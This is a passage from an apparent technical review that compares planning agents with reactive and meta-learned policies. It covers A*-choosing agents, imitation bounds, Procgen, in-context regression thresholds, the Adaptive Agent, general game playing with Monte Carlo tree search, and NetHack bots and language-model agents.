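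Hamrick and colleagues question whether planning produces generalisation. They argue that search fails in new situations if the policy and value estimates fail there, and that it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all if those estimates carry over. However, each of their agents trained on only one task, so the experiments don't show what happens when one agent has to learn many.

### An agent that chooses when to plan

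Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, gave an agent both means of control and trained it to choose between them. They used five tasks:

- **Box Push:** a small version of Sokoban with three boxes on a 6 × 6 grid.
- **DoorKey:** the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal.
- **Fetch:** a robot arm with seven joints moves its gripper around obstacles.
- **Maze:** the agent finds its way across a grid.
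- **Navigation:** the agent moves freely around obstacles instead of from square to square.

Each task had 20 layouts. The reactive policy, a group of four networks, learned by copying a planner on half of them, so the other half were unfamiliar. The planner ran the A* route-finding algorithm with an exact model of the task. It could make short, medium or long plans, ranging from 2 to 15 steps depending on the task. The agent finished each plan before choosing again.

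The choosing agent received an estimate of the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from its last few decisions. Each action took one unit of time and each step of planning added half a unit, so a ten-step plan took 15 units to make and carry out. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Task | Always react | Always plan, at the best length | Choose each time | Share of choices that were reactive |
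|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 24.3 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 25.1 | 23.8% |
| Fetch | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 12.2 | 77.0% |
| Maze | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 19.3 | 51.1% |
| Navigation | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 39.6 | 20.0% |

The agent that could choose between planning and reacting did best on every task, though only narrowly in DoorKey and Navigation. An agent that always planned did much better than one that always reacted, but half the layouts were deliberately ones the reactive policy had never practised on. The comparison is fairer than MuZero's in one respect, because the score includes a penalty for planning time. However, the penalty depends on how far ahead the planner looks rather than how much computation it performs.

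### Why the robot arm reacted and Box Push planned

In Fetch, more than three-quarters of the agent's choices were reactive. Labiosa and Hanna think the reactive policy partly carried over to unfamiliar layouts but couldn't complete the task there on its own. Occasional planning was enough to correct it, and the average time fell from 132.4 to 12.2.

Reactive choices made up 77% of all choices, but each covered only one step, while a short plan covered five and a long plan fifteen. In 100 choices with the same mix, the reactive ones would cover 77 steps and the plans up to 138. The arm may therefore have made most of its movements while following a plan, even though only 23% of its choices were to plan.

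In Box Push, the agent chose long plans 55.6% of the time and reacted the rest of the time, never using short or medium plans. As in full Sokoban, a bad push can make the level unsolvable, and a five-step search often stops before it finds a way to get the boxes to their goals. An agent that always made short plans needed 306.1 units of time, more than twice as many as one that always reacted. Looking 15 steps ahead adds only 7.5 units, far less than the 109 units by which the agent that always reacted trailed the agent that could choose.

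The agent also needed a way to tell when it was at risk. Without the uncertainty estimate, its time in Box Push rose from 24.3 to 73.9. In this task, it had trouble recognising from the other information alone which layouts the reactive policy could handle.

### How planning removes the need for itself

When Labiosa and Hanna varied the number of familiar layouts, the agent's share of reactive choices rose and fell roughly with it. Once every layout was familiar, the agent stopped planning. Slower planning also made the agent react more often, even in some situations where the reactive policy chose worse actions, because the time saved was worth more than choosing better actions.

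Adding a small amount of random noise to the agent's actions had a similar effect. The average share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% of choices to 5%. The agent couldn't revise a plan halfway through, so an early disturbance could spoil the rest of the plan. An agent that replanned after each step might have kept more of the advantage of planning.

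In a last experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the reactive policy kept learning from the agent's new plans during training. The agent planned in unfamiliar layouts, which became familiar as the reactive networks learned to copy those plans. Planning earned more reward at first, but the reactive policy caught up by learning from the plans, and by the end of training the agent always acted reactively.

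This probably depends on the set of layouts being small. If training kept adding new layouts that had little in common with earlier ones, the reactive policy would keep encountering situations it couldn't handle.

### A theorem about imitators and many tasks

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) give a formal reason in *World Action Planner* why a planner might cope better with many tasks. All the tasks take place in the same world, where actions have the same effects, but each task rewards different things. An *imitator* learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A planner sees no demonstrations, but explores the world to learn what actions do and then works out how to perform each task. It can also score any outcome on any task.

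Suppose there are C tasks of H steps each, S possible states and K demonstrations in total. An agent can earn at most 1 point per step. The theorem states that for any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which its average score falls short of the best possible by at least roughly

min(H, H × S × C / K),

ignoring constants. The shortfall grows with the number of tasks because each demonstration shows the right actions for only one of them. With 10 steps, 20 states and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound works out as follows. The last column restores the constants from the proof, assuming four possible actions.

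| Tasks | Demonstrations per task | Shortfall, constants ignored | Shortfall with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 20 | 10 (the maximum) | 2.5 |

The planner's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of tasks, since everything it learns about the world helps with all of them. But the guarantee is very loose. In this example it gives no useful bound until the planner has explored for about 1.6 million episodes, so the theorem doesn't show that a planner with 10,000 episodes would beat the imitator. For a target shortfall of 1 point, the planner's guarantee requires fewer episodes than the imitator's bound only when there are more than about 800,000 tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept that imitation is the better method when there are few tasks and many states.

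The proof also depends on an extreme case. The agent stays in its starting state whatever it does, so the example requires no foresight. In each state, one action earns reward, and the expert's choice of action in one task gives no information about any other task. This is the old assumption that every task needs a completely different policy.

The planner's advantage in this example therefore comes entirely from being able to score outcomes. As Zhang and colleagues note, giving the imitator an exact model of the world wouldn't help it. If the planner had to learn each task's rewards separately, it would face the same shortfall as the imitator.

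The theorem compares planning with imitation, so it doesn't show that planning gets more reward than a reactive policy trained by reward. Such a policy can try actions that no expert demonstrated and learn from the resulting rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that with finitely many states and actions, there is no general gap in the amount of data that model-based and model-free learning need.

### A policy that can't express the best choice

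Their second theorem concerns what a policy can represent, so it applies however the policy learned. It assumes the policy scores each action with a polynomial in a description of the task. In the example behind the proof, the best first action switches back and forth as the task gradually changes. With 50 actions there are 100 switches, and a polynomial needs a degree of at least 50 to reproduce them all. A planner can instead store a short description of the world and the rewards, then calculate the best action for each task.

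This resembles the route-finder in the maze example, but here the loss of reward is tiny. With 50 actions, a policy that always took the same first action and then chose well would lose at most 0.001 points out of about 1, because the two options are nearly equally good for every task. The theorem proves that a limited policy can't always match the planner's choices, but it doesn't prove that those choices earn much more.

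### Robots in new scenes

The robot experiments show much larger differences. World Action Planner uses a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text, to propose a movement. A learned world model then generates a video of what would happen. The vision-language model checks for problems such as a collision, corrects the movement, and compares a few nearby alternatives before the robot acts.

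Zhang and colleagues compared this system with π0.5, a robot policy trained on demonstrations, and with DreamSteer, which uses a world model to choose among actions that π0.5 proposes. They also tested their system without the imagined videos. The table gives success rates in four kinds of unfamiliar situation.

| System | Two familiar tasks in a row | Objects in new places | New tasks in simulation | New tasks on a real robot |
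|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| DreamSteer | 20.0% | 10.7% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| World Action Planner without imagined videos | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| World Action Planner | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

π0.5 succeeded 95.8% of the time on the individual tasks it had trained on. When the researchers combined two of these tasks, it often completed the first and then stopped, because no demonstration included the move from the end of one task to the start of the next. It succeeded more often (44%) when the second task was closing a drawer right beside the robot's gripper. When objects had moved, it tended to reach for their old positions.

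The gap between the bottom two rows is the best evidence for planning, since both systems use the same vision-language model and robot controls. Imagining the consequences of actions added 30 to 55 percentage points. Much of the gain in simulation came from a small amount of search, as with MuZero. Checking and correcting a single imagined movement raised success on new layouts from 37.7% to 66%, and comparing nearby alternatives raised it to 82%.

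DreamSteer did poorly even though it also predicts outcomes. It chooses among a policy's proposals, which doesn't help much if the policy reaches for the wrong place. MuZero's search depended on its network's suggestions in a similar way.

On the real robot, the world model learned from ten failed attempts to put a green can in a basket. The planner then succeeded in 70% of trials with that can and 60% with a purple can that was not in those attempts. π0.5 scored 0%, but this result is less informative because the same failures were its only examples from the new setting. More generally, World Action Planner combines several large models and needs extra time to generate its videos, so its lead over π0.5 does not reflect a comparison at equal compute and time.

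### When unfamiliarity favours a planner

Search added little in MuZero's unfamiliar mazes, but planning helped a great deal with unfamiliar layouts in the two 2026 studies. This is probably because the planners evaluate the outcome of a plan differently. Labiosa and Hanna's planner had an exact model and a known goal. World Action Planner used a vision-language model that could recognise a can in a basket in an unfamiliar scene. MuZero learned its value estimates from its training mazes, so in unfamiliar mazes they became less reliable, as did its policy.

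A planner therefore outperforms a reactive policy in unfamiliar situations when its knowledge carries over to them better than the policy does. Reward favours the planner only if this advantage also appears during training. On the tasks π0.5 had trained on, a perfect planner could have improved its success rate by only 4.2 percentage points. The large differences appeared on tasks outside its training, so they could not have influenced what it learned.

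## Game levels and learning to learn: what more training tasks do

Training rewards skill at unfamiliar tasks only when it keeps supplying new tasks instead of repeating the same few. Several research groups have therefore varied the number or variety of training tasks while keeping the training method the same.

A good score on a new task can come from generalising, learning or planning. The maze example shows how they differ:

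- **Generalising** means doing well on tasks that were not in training. The wall-following rule does this in new mazes.
- **Learning** here means getting better at a task through experience of it, while the network's weights stay fixed. An agent that remembers its dead ends gets out faster on its second attempt.
- **Planning** means comparing options by their consequences before acting, as the route-finder does.

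An agent that follows walls can score well on new mazes without learning anything about them, and so can one that avoids dead ends it has already found but never compares two routes. High scores on new tasks are therefore not enough to show that breadth favours planners without evidence that the agents are planning.

### Thousands of game levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each time, and then tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on their training levels than on new ones. In some games, closing this gap took about 10,000 training levels.

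Agents that always played the levels in the same order did even worse on new levels. They became competent at the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In the maze example, adding mazes could only lower the agent's training score. But in many Procgen games, as in Sokoban, the training score rose once the set of levels was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that a varied set works as a curriculum.

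In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) found a pattern closer to the maze example. They trained agents on 1 to 10,000 levels of four multiplayer games, including a cooking game and capture the flag. As the number of training levels rose, scores on 100 unseen levels rose too, while scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly. A policy that works across all levels may do a little worse on any one level than a policy tuned to that level.

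The Procgen agents were reactive, choosing each action from a single picture of the screen, with no search and no memory of earlier pictures. The games mainly test whether an agent can recognise important objects and respond with the right movements, so they give little reason to expect planning. It remains possible, because nobody in this study looked for plans inside the networks, and the Sokoban results show that a network without memory can form them. The simplest explanation is that training on more levels replaced heuristics for particular levels with heuristics that work on most levels, such as jumping when an obstacle is close.

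### Would a planner have scored higher on Procgen?

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a reactive agent on the same games. The reactive agent used MuZero's code and network design, but had no world model or tree search. Both trained on 500 levels of each game. MuZero scored higher on unseen levels, and after 30 million frames it also beat the best earlier methods, which had trained for 200 million frames.

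This is some evidence that planning helps when levels vary, but it doesn't show that the agent has to look far ahead. Anand and colleagues count both searching before each action and using a model to produce training targets as planning, and they acknowledge that looking one step ahead may be enough in these games. MuZero also used more computation each time it acted.

A second comparison used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. MuZero, which plans, outperformed the reactive agent on the training tasks when both trained on 45 of them together. MuZero's methods helped less on tasks with goals that were not in training. A likely reason, as in the unfamiliar Minipacman mazes, is that its value estimates did not carry over.

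### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

Researchers can control breadth more precisely with small mathematical problems. In *linear regression*, the aim is to work out a hidden rule from examples. If the rule is "multiply by 3", an input of 2 gives an output of 6 plus some random error. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used rules with eight hidden numbers instead of one. They gave a transformer up to 16 examples of a rule and trained it to predict the next output. Each rule counts as one task, and the transformer has to infer the rule from the examples alone.

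It could do this by storing the training rules, checking how well each fits the examples and averaging them, giving most weight to the best fits. Or it could use *ridge regression*, a formula that calculates a rule directly from the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero to allow for error.

The table shows the results of both methods on a simpler problem with one hidden number. The training rules are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the random error is as large as in the experiment.

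| True rule | Examples seen | Estimate from the list | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 (in training) | one: 1 gives 3 | × 3.0 | × 2.4 |
| × 5 (new) | one: 1 gives 5 | × 3.0 | × 4.0 |
| × 5 (new) | four: 1 gives 5 each time | × 3.0 | × 4.7 |

The list does better on rules from training, especially with few examples. It fails on the new rule no matter how many examples it gets, because it can't give an answer outside the range of its entries.

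With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's errors closely matched those of the list. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards the formula's. To find where the behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more examples of the same tasks. The extra training made it behave more like the list if the number of tasks was below a threshold, and more like the formula if it was above. Above the threshold, the network also became better at new tasks, even though the extra training included none. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their standard network and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one.

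The threshold rose only moderately as the rules gained more hidden numbers, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 numbers to 65,000 with 32. The range of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of hidden numbers, so the network didn't need training tasks that covered it densely.

### The general solution did not have the best training score

For any finite number of training tasks, the list is the best possible predictor on those tasks. Greater task breadth nevertheless changed which solution training found. Above the threshold, the networks learned the formula, even though the list would have given a slightly lower training error.

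A shortage of storage might explain this. At the upper end of each threshold range, the list would contain 262,144 numbers for the standard network and 32,768 for the small one. By a common rule of thumb for transformers, the two networks have about 1.6 million and 200,000 weights, so each list would contain about a sixth as many numbers as its network has weights. That doesn't look impossible to store, but the network also needs weights to compare the entries with the examples.

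The evidence on storage is mixed. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, as we would expect if the larger network could store more tasks, but making the standard network wider did not. The standard network also outperformed a deliberately blurred version of the list on new tasks, so it wasn't just storing the training rules imprecisely. A preference for simple solutions in the training process probably contributed, since a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold.

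### How different the tasks must be

The breadth of a training set depends on how varied its tasks are, as well as how many it has. To separate the two, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, represented each task's rule as an arrow in ten dimensions. They picked a central arrow and trained networks only on rules within a certain angle of it. At 15 degrees the training rules are all similar, and at 180 degrees they can point in any direction.

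Below about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new rules from inside the training range and worse on rules outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction, including those opposite the central arrow. When the examples contained random error, the change came at about 135 degrees. The 120-degree threshold stayed the same in networks with 2, 3 or 10 layers and for rules with as few as three numbers.

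In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so rules within 120 degrees make up about 94% of all rules, rather than the two thirds the angle might suggest. Those within 135 degrees make up more than 99%. The networks needed a very wide range of training tasks before they could handle the few remaining rules as well as the rest, but they began to improve much earlier. Networks trained within 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of directions, already did better on distant rules than any method confined to the training range could.

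Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks at different angles. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks could solve new tasks only if they resembled the training tasks. Networks needed training tasks that were both numerous and varied to solve new tasks of every kind in the experiment.

Even then, the new tasks were all linear rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested a transformer on kinds of function it had not been trained on. It behaved as if it were choosing a familiar kind of function and adjusting it to fit the examples. Training on many tasks from one family therefore doesn't guarantee success on tasks from another.

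### When longer training undoes generality

Whether a model uses a general solution or a specialised one can also change during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed small transformers as they learned the regression problem with 1 to 32,768 tasks.

| Number of training tasks | What happened during training |
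|---|---|
| Very few | The network moved straight towards the list |
| 16 to 128 | It first approached the formula, then specialised in its training tasks |
| 182 and 256 | It ended somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | It moved towards the formula and stayed there |

The thresholds are much lower than those Raventós and colleagues found with different networks and a different amount of random error, so none of these numbers should be treated as a constant. Raventós and colleagues had seen the same change of direction below their threshold. In their small networks, doubling the number of tasks delayed this change by about 40%.

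Carroll and colleagues explain the turn as a changing balance between accuracy and simplicity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics in which, after *n* training examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × error + complexity × log n.

Suppose the formula's error is 0.01 higher than the list's, but its complexity is 50 lower (both numbers are invented). After 10,000 examples, the extra error adds 100 to the formula's total and its lower complexity subtracts about 460, so the formula is preferred. After 100,000 examples, the extra error adds 1,000 and the lower complexity subtracts only about 576, so the list is preferred. The switch comes at about 54,500 examples. With more tasks, the list's accuracy advantage shrinks, and if it halves to 0.005, the switch moves to about 117,000 examples.

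Carroll and colleagues' measurements of error and complexity broadly fit this account. But the result describes ideal Bayesian inference, whereas they trained these networks with gradient descent. It also implies that every network should specialise eventually, yet those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. The researchers don't know whether the networks were too small, the training was too short, or something else was the cause.

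A general method can appear early in training and then disappear if the same tasks keep repeating. Labiosa and Hanna's agent similarly stopped planning once every layout was familiar. A fixed set of tasks, even a fairly large one, may therefore reward generality only for a while.

### Three phases in learning to learn

The same pattern appears in a more realistic problem. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the images in a fixed way and reassigned the labels, so that a scrambled 7 might have the label 2. A transformer saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

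With few training tasks, the network memorised them all, so it was accurate from the first image and did not improve as it saw more. With more tasks, it used the first few images to identify which training task it had been given, so it improved on familiar tasks but not on new ones. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples.

After training only on digits, this last kind of network could also learn from other kinds of pictures. Given 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time. Ordinary gradient descent reached 51% with the same number of examples. On small colour photographs, the network's accuracy was only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories.

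For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained a simpler network that saw one image at a time and so could not learn from examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, much like the maze agent with room for 200 routes. The transformer did not have this limit because one learning procedure works for any number of tasks.

In his dissertation, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) distinguishes between systems that quickly learn tasks similar to those in training and systems that can learn very different ones. He considers most meta-learning work to be the first kind. The step from digits to clothing is a partial example of the second, because both are sets of small grey images with ten labels.

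### The Adaptive Agent

In regression and image labelling, a prediction has no effect on what input the network gets next. The problem is harder for an agent that has to explore, because its actions determine what it can learn. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent on billions of tasks in a simulated 3D world.

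Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what objects do. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent often can't see the rules, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it discovers in the first trial to earn reward in the second.

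The agent trained with one to six trials per task. On 1,000 new tasks, extra trials raised its score in more than 80% of cases, and it kept improving up to 13 trials. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 tasks the researchers wrote by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although lag may have lowered the humans' scores. The agent failed at a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training.

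Bauer and colleagues measured the effect of breadth by training agents on pools of 25 billion and 200 million tasks. Agents trained on the smaller pool scored lower on new tasks, particularly the ones agents found hardest. Scores dropped more for the larger of two networks, perhaps because it could fit the smaller pool's tasks too closely.

These totals exaggerate the difference in breadth because each is the product of two much smaller numbers. The large pool pairs 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules, while the small one pairs 4,000 with 50,000. The agent also tried at most about a twentieth of the 25 billion tasks, since its main training run lasted 100 billion steps and each trial took at least 75. With so little repetition, memorizing solutions to particular tasks would have earned it very little reward.

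A large pool of tasks was not enough by itself. Agents did much worse when they trained on randomly picked tasks than when a program selected tasks at the edge of their ability. A standard recurrent network also failed to adapt, while networks that could look back at specific earlier moments succeeded. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces the field up to this agent, notes that the larger pool helped most when the agent had several trials.

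### Later agents

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) later extended this approach in *Vintix II*, training one agent on hundreds of tasks from several domains. The agent did clearly better on held-out tasks than earlier agents that had learned by imitating the learning histories of other programs.

Progress on entirely new tasks has been less even. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wider range of training environments raised scores on Meta-World's unseen robot tasks, but the tasks remained difficult for every method tested. Later that year, the agent in *METTA* (2026) achieved success rates on such tasks up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of rival methods. All these methods trained on the same benchmark, so the lead reflects a better way of learning from the tasks rather than a wider range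 of tasks.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, including Mastermind and maze navigation. The games are so different that no fixed strategy for one would work in another, but a broad heuristic such as "try whatever would reveal the most" could still help in several.

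### Learning that looks like planning

The regression and image experiments selected a way of learning but could not have selected a planner, because their tasks involve no sequences of actions to compare. The ridge formula is closely related to the line-fitting formula that Oliver Sourbut called a powerful heuristic.

The Adaptive Agent had to choose actions, so training could have rewarded planning. During training it learned to predict rewards up to four steps ahead, and those predictions helped improve its policy. When it acted, it followed that policy without running a search. It may have planned inside its network, but its behaviour doesn't establish this, because a rule to try untested combinations and repeat whatever worked would produce much the same improvement from one trial to the next.

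Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the internal workings of a network whose behaviour seems to require planning. They trained a small transformer on many grids and branching mazes. In each one, it received a record of earlier exploration and had to choose the best move from a given position. In new 5 × 5 grids, it did almost as well as possible after seeing the reward only once in the record. When the record showed a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random movement. These shortcuts often crossed squares that were not in the record.

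Training on many mazes produced a network that learned quickly and could take shortcuts through unseen squares. It represented the layout of the grid, but its calculations matched neither a standard planning method nor the gradual updating of a habit learner. It worked out partial results while reading the record, stored them in memory and looked them up when it had to move. Its training had also supplied the correct move for every position, so this was partly amortised planning.

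## General game playing and NetHack: unknown rules against a very long game

The meta-learning agents practised on thousands or billions of tasks before they met a new one. In general game playing, a program gets the complete rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before the first move and has no earlier games to learn from. Programs that search have dominated the general game playing competition. But a program with hand-written rules won a 2021 competition in NetHack, a single game that can last for hundreds of thousands of turns.

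### Playing a game from its rules

A Stanford University research group created the general game playing format, and the annual competition began in 2005. Björnsson and Finnsson's *CADIAPLAYER* (2009) describes the format and their program, which won the competition in 2007 and 2008.

A server sends every program a description of the game, written in a logical language. It gives the starting position, the legal moves, how each move changes the position, when the game ends and what each outcome is worth, from 0 to 100 points. A *start clock* sets how long the program can prepare, and a *play clock* sets how long it can think about each move. The language can describe puzzles and games for any number of players, as long as they involve no chance or hidden information.

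Developers can't write rules for particular games because they don't know which games will come up. The 2007 preliminary rounds used more than 40 types of game. The organisers also replace the names in the description with meaningless ones, so a program can't recognise chess by its vocabulary and load a library of openings.

General heuristics are still possible, such as "keep more pieces than the opponent" or "keep many moves available". The first successful programs used features like these to judge the positions their searches reached. But a general heuristic can favor bad moves. In the *misère* version of a board game, for example, the player who reaches the usual winning position loses.

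### Monte Carlo tree search

CadiaPlayer avoids judging unfinished positions by playing imaginary games to the end. It keeps a tree of the positions it has explored, with the average result of each move, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree, preferring those with good results and those it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
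3. It plays random moves for all the players until the game ends.
4. It uses the final score to update the average of every move it followed in the tree.

It then plays the move with the highest average. Random play is informative because the player in the better position tends to win more often. AlphaZero and MuZero use a neural network to guide their versions of this method.

In step 1, the program picks the move with the highest value of

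average result + C × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of imaginary games that have passed through the position and n is the number that tried this move. Björnsson and Finnsson set C to 40. Suppose that after 100 games, move A has averaged 60 points in 90 tries and move B has averaged 50 points in 10. A's total is about 69 and B's is about 77, so the next game tries B, in case its poor average was bad luck.

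In the second half of the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer won over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals won less than 70%. According to *Playout Policy Adaptation for Games*, every winner from 2007 until that paper appeared used Monte Carlo tree search.

More search also helped in direct tests. Björnsson and Finnsson compared CadiaPlayer's tree search with a simpler program that played random games from the current position and picked the move with the best average result. The tree search won between 77% and 93% of the points in eight board games. In four of those games, a program with twice the thinking time won 63% to 78% of the points against an otherwise identical program. All of these programs search, so the comparisons don't measure the reward gap between a planner and heuristics.

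### What heuristics added to the search

Random play can mislead a program when the opponent has only one good reply. Breakthrough is a board game in which the first player to reach the far side wins. In one position, CadiaPlayer favored advancing a piece to a square where the opponent could capture it. The advance looked strong because random opponents usually missed the capture, and every other reply lost.

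Björnsson and Finnsson therefore had the program learn a heuristic while it played. It kept an average result for each move, regardless of the position, and favoured moves with high averages during the imaginary games. The improved version won 88.8% of the points against the original in Breakthrough and 59% in Othello, where taking a corner is nearly always good. In Connect-4 and Quarto it won about half, so the heuristic added nothing. *Playout Policy Adaptation for Games* reports that another way of learning to play better imaginary games helped in most of ten games, but not in Go or Nogo. Tak, Winands and Björnsson point out in *N-Grams and the Last-Good-Reply Policy applied in General Game Playing* that tree search depends heavily on how the program chooses moves in the imaginary games.

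Search can perform poorly even with an exact model of the game. Björnsson and Finnsson call their search "helpless" on complex puzzles with many possible positions, where a program needs a well-informed heuristic to guide it. Their search also struggled in some chess-like games, because random play can continue for a long time without making progress.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

In NetHack, the player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. The computer generates a new dungeon for every game, the map is hidden until the player explores it, and death is permanent. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test for AI agents. It reports that successful games by experts usually last tens of thousands of turns, and that the average successful game can easily last hundreds of thousands.

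The NetHack Challenge accepted both hand-written programs and trained agents. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions. Agents had to play every type of character, from sturdy Valkyries to fragile Tourists.

No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places. The best, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural network category. Even that entry used a network only for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the hand-written bots' lead over neural approaches at more than fourfold.

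A score of 5,300 is only just above a human beginner's, and winning players average 6.98 million. Score is also an imperfect measure of progress. Some entrants deliberately kept their agents on the first level, where weak characters survive longer but can't get any closer to the amulet.

Most of the neural entries learned by trial and error without a world model or a search program, so the Challenge mainly compared hand-written heuristics with learned ones. It shows that hand-written heuristics can do well in a very long game, but not that they would beat a good planner, because no strong planner took part.

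### NetHack since 2021

Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded AutoAscend's games and trained networks to copy them. Their best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier networks when both learned only from recorded games, and 25% higher when both could also learn from their own games. It still scored below AutoAscend, and they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

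Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, trained an agent on 30 billion steps of NetHack. It learns one policy for raising its score and another for restoring its health, and a controller decides which to use and for how long. The agent clearly outscored agents with a single policy and was still improving when training stopped. In a smaller test, it learned to retreat from a horde of zombies to heal, which earns nothing at first but lets it win later fights. Like the Sokoban agents, it learned to act on delayed consequences without a search program. The researchers compared it with other learned agents, mostly playing as a Monk, one of the easier characters, so we can't tell from these results whether it would beat AutoAscend.

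Language models do badly when they have to choose individual keystrokes. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The average score rose from 84 to 318, and the average cost of a game fell by 86%. The hand-written skills therefore helped the models much as rules had helped the bots.

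A rule library always has gaps. When GPT-5 got stuck in a vault, where a guard demands that the player drop any gold, no skill covered the situation. After several failed attempts, the model used single keystrokes to drop the gold and walk out. AutoAscend has a rule for this case because its developers anticipated it.

The highest scores for language models come from *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), in which models could revise their own notes, rules and tools after every ten games. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The five other models stayed below 2,000, and two got worse.

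| Player | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend, hand-written rules | 5,300 (median) | Hambro and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-4B after reinforcement learning, single keystrokes | 335 (mean) | Cupiał and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-4B after reinforcement learning, hand-written skills | 675 (mean) | Cupiał and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, first rounds | about 2,000 (mean) | Singh and colleagues |
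| Claude Opus 5.5, after 36 to 40 revisions | about 6,000 (mean) | Singh and colleagues |

Claude's mean of 6,000 doesn't necessarily beat AutoAscend's median of 5,300, because a few very good games can raise a mean a lot. One of Claude's games scored 25,822, which adds nearly 2,600 points to the mean of ten games. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, so its mean was probably well above its median. AutoAscend probably still leads trained networks, but Claude Opus 5.5 may be close to it or even ahead.

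Other researchers measure *progression*, a NetHack metric introduced in *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models. It uses the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level an agent reaches to estimate how often human players who got that far went on to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier published game reached 20.6%, while an agent using GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in a first game and 40.8% within a series of five. The dungeon stayed the same within each series and the agent could search a complete log of its earlier attempts, so the second figure reflects play under much more familiar conditions.

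### Is AutoAscend partly a planner?

AutoAscend compares possible actions as well as following fixed rules. In a fight, it considers 34 options: moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in any of eight directions, waiting, or writing a word that scares monsters away. It scores each option with a hand-written formula and takes the highest. Before zapping a wand, it simulates how the ray could bounce off the walls and how likely each path is. In NetHack's Sokoban puzzles, it checks for monsters before pushing a boulder where it would cut off part of the level.

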